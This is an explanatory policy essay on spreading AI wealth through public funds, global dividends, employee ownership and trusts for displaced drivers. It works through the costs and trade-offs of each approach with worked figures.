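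An independent commission would keep one president from directing the companies, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Yet at a payout of $1,000 per person, a decision that lowered AI stocks by 10% would cost a family of four about $400 a year. A fund that holds only AI companies therefore gives every voter a small reason to oppose safety rules. A diversified fund like the one OpenAI describes would greatly weaken that reason. Non-voting stock would keep the commission out of management, but it would also remove the democratic control that Sanders wants.

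Trammell and Ho raise the opposite worry, that people without some control over capital couldn't count on being paid. Workers have had political power partly because they could strike. If machines did the work, governments might eventually stop supporting people who had nothing to withhold. Trammell and Ho doubt that this is inevitable, since rich countries already pay generous pensions to people who no longer work. Alaska gives a small reason for caution, because its legislature cut the dividend while almost every voter was receiving it. Stock in each resident's own name would be harder to redirect, though some people would sell it early unless the law stopped them.

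### Who counts as the public

National funds leave out most of the people AI might put out of work. A call center worker in Manila could lose a job to an American system and receive nothing from an American fund. Windfall Trust wants a global dividend. Its paper *The Missing Institution* warns that countries with leading AI labs may capture a disproportionate share of the value from AI, while those that depend on cheap labor or money sent home by emigrants struggle to adapt.

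Other governments could buy AI stock themselves, as Norway's fund does. Poor countries mostly lack the money to do so, though their residents need the income more. A global dividend would reach them, but it would be small at current values. If the whole world shared the $350 billion a year that the Sanders fund might pay, each person would get about $43. That would matter to someone living on $2 a day, but American voters would have to give up their $1,000 to pay for it.

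### Combining a fund with employee ownership

Unlike a dividend from a national fund, employee ownership can give workers such as nurses and machinists a say in which tasks to hand over to AI, though many ESOPs give them little. Employee ownership also needs no new public body. The owner of an 80-person machine shop can sell it to an ESOP next year under existing law, while a national fund would have no practical way to manage small stakes in thousands of such shops.

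The earlier example of an $800,000 AI company with one employee and a $200,000 restaurant with two shows what a mix would do. In each column, someone other than the old owners receives 30% of both companies:

| Household | All to each company's staff | Half to staff, half to a public fund | All to a public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company's employee | $240,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Each restaurant worker | $30,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
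| Teacher | $0 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Unemployed clerk | $0 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The restaurant workers do better with a fund, even though they lose half of their own employer's stock, because most of the value is at the AI company. Only the AI company's employee would prefer no fund. Workers in that position, such as those at SK Hynix and Anthropic, also have the most power to resist one.

Instead of a fixed split, a law could let workers share profit up to a cap and send anything above it to a fund. Peru's profit-sharing law already works much like this. It limits each worker's share to 18 months' pay, and the excess goes to worker training, job creation and regional public works. Under such a rule, as automation reduced a company's staff, the capped shares would add up to less and more of the profit would automatically go to the public. In Mexico, by contrast, the company keeps what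 exceeds the cap.

Two other proposals would attach conditions to government support or permits. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* proposes requiring worker equity at federally supported ventures that rely heavily on AI. Delilah Rothenberg of the Predistribution Initiative, a nonprofit that works with investors, would grant driverless taxi permits only to companies that pay into a trust for the drivers they displace. In ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, she objects that a central fund leaves economic power concentrated and most people dependent on the fund's modest payments.

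Drivers would run this trust and divide the money among current income, stock in the taxi companies and diversified accounts. At the suggested rate of 15%, the trust would collect $3 from a $20 fare. It would give displaced workers both money and a vote, which neither an ESOP nor Alaska's fund does. The trust depends, however, on knowing whom the machines replaced. A city can identify its taxi drivers, but nobody could list the clerks, translators and junior programmers whom companies would have hired without AI.

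Even a generous mix would not provide enough income for people who need a wage. Paying $30,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $8.1 trillion a year. At a 5% payout, the fund would need $162 trillion, far more than all listed US companies are worth today. Until AI makes capital much more valuable, a fund could supplement wages, unemployment insurance and pensions but not replace them.
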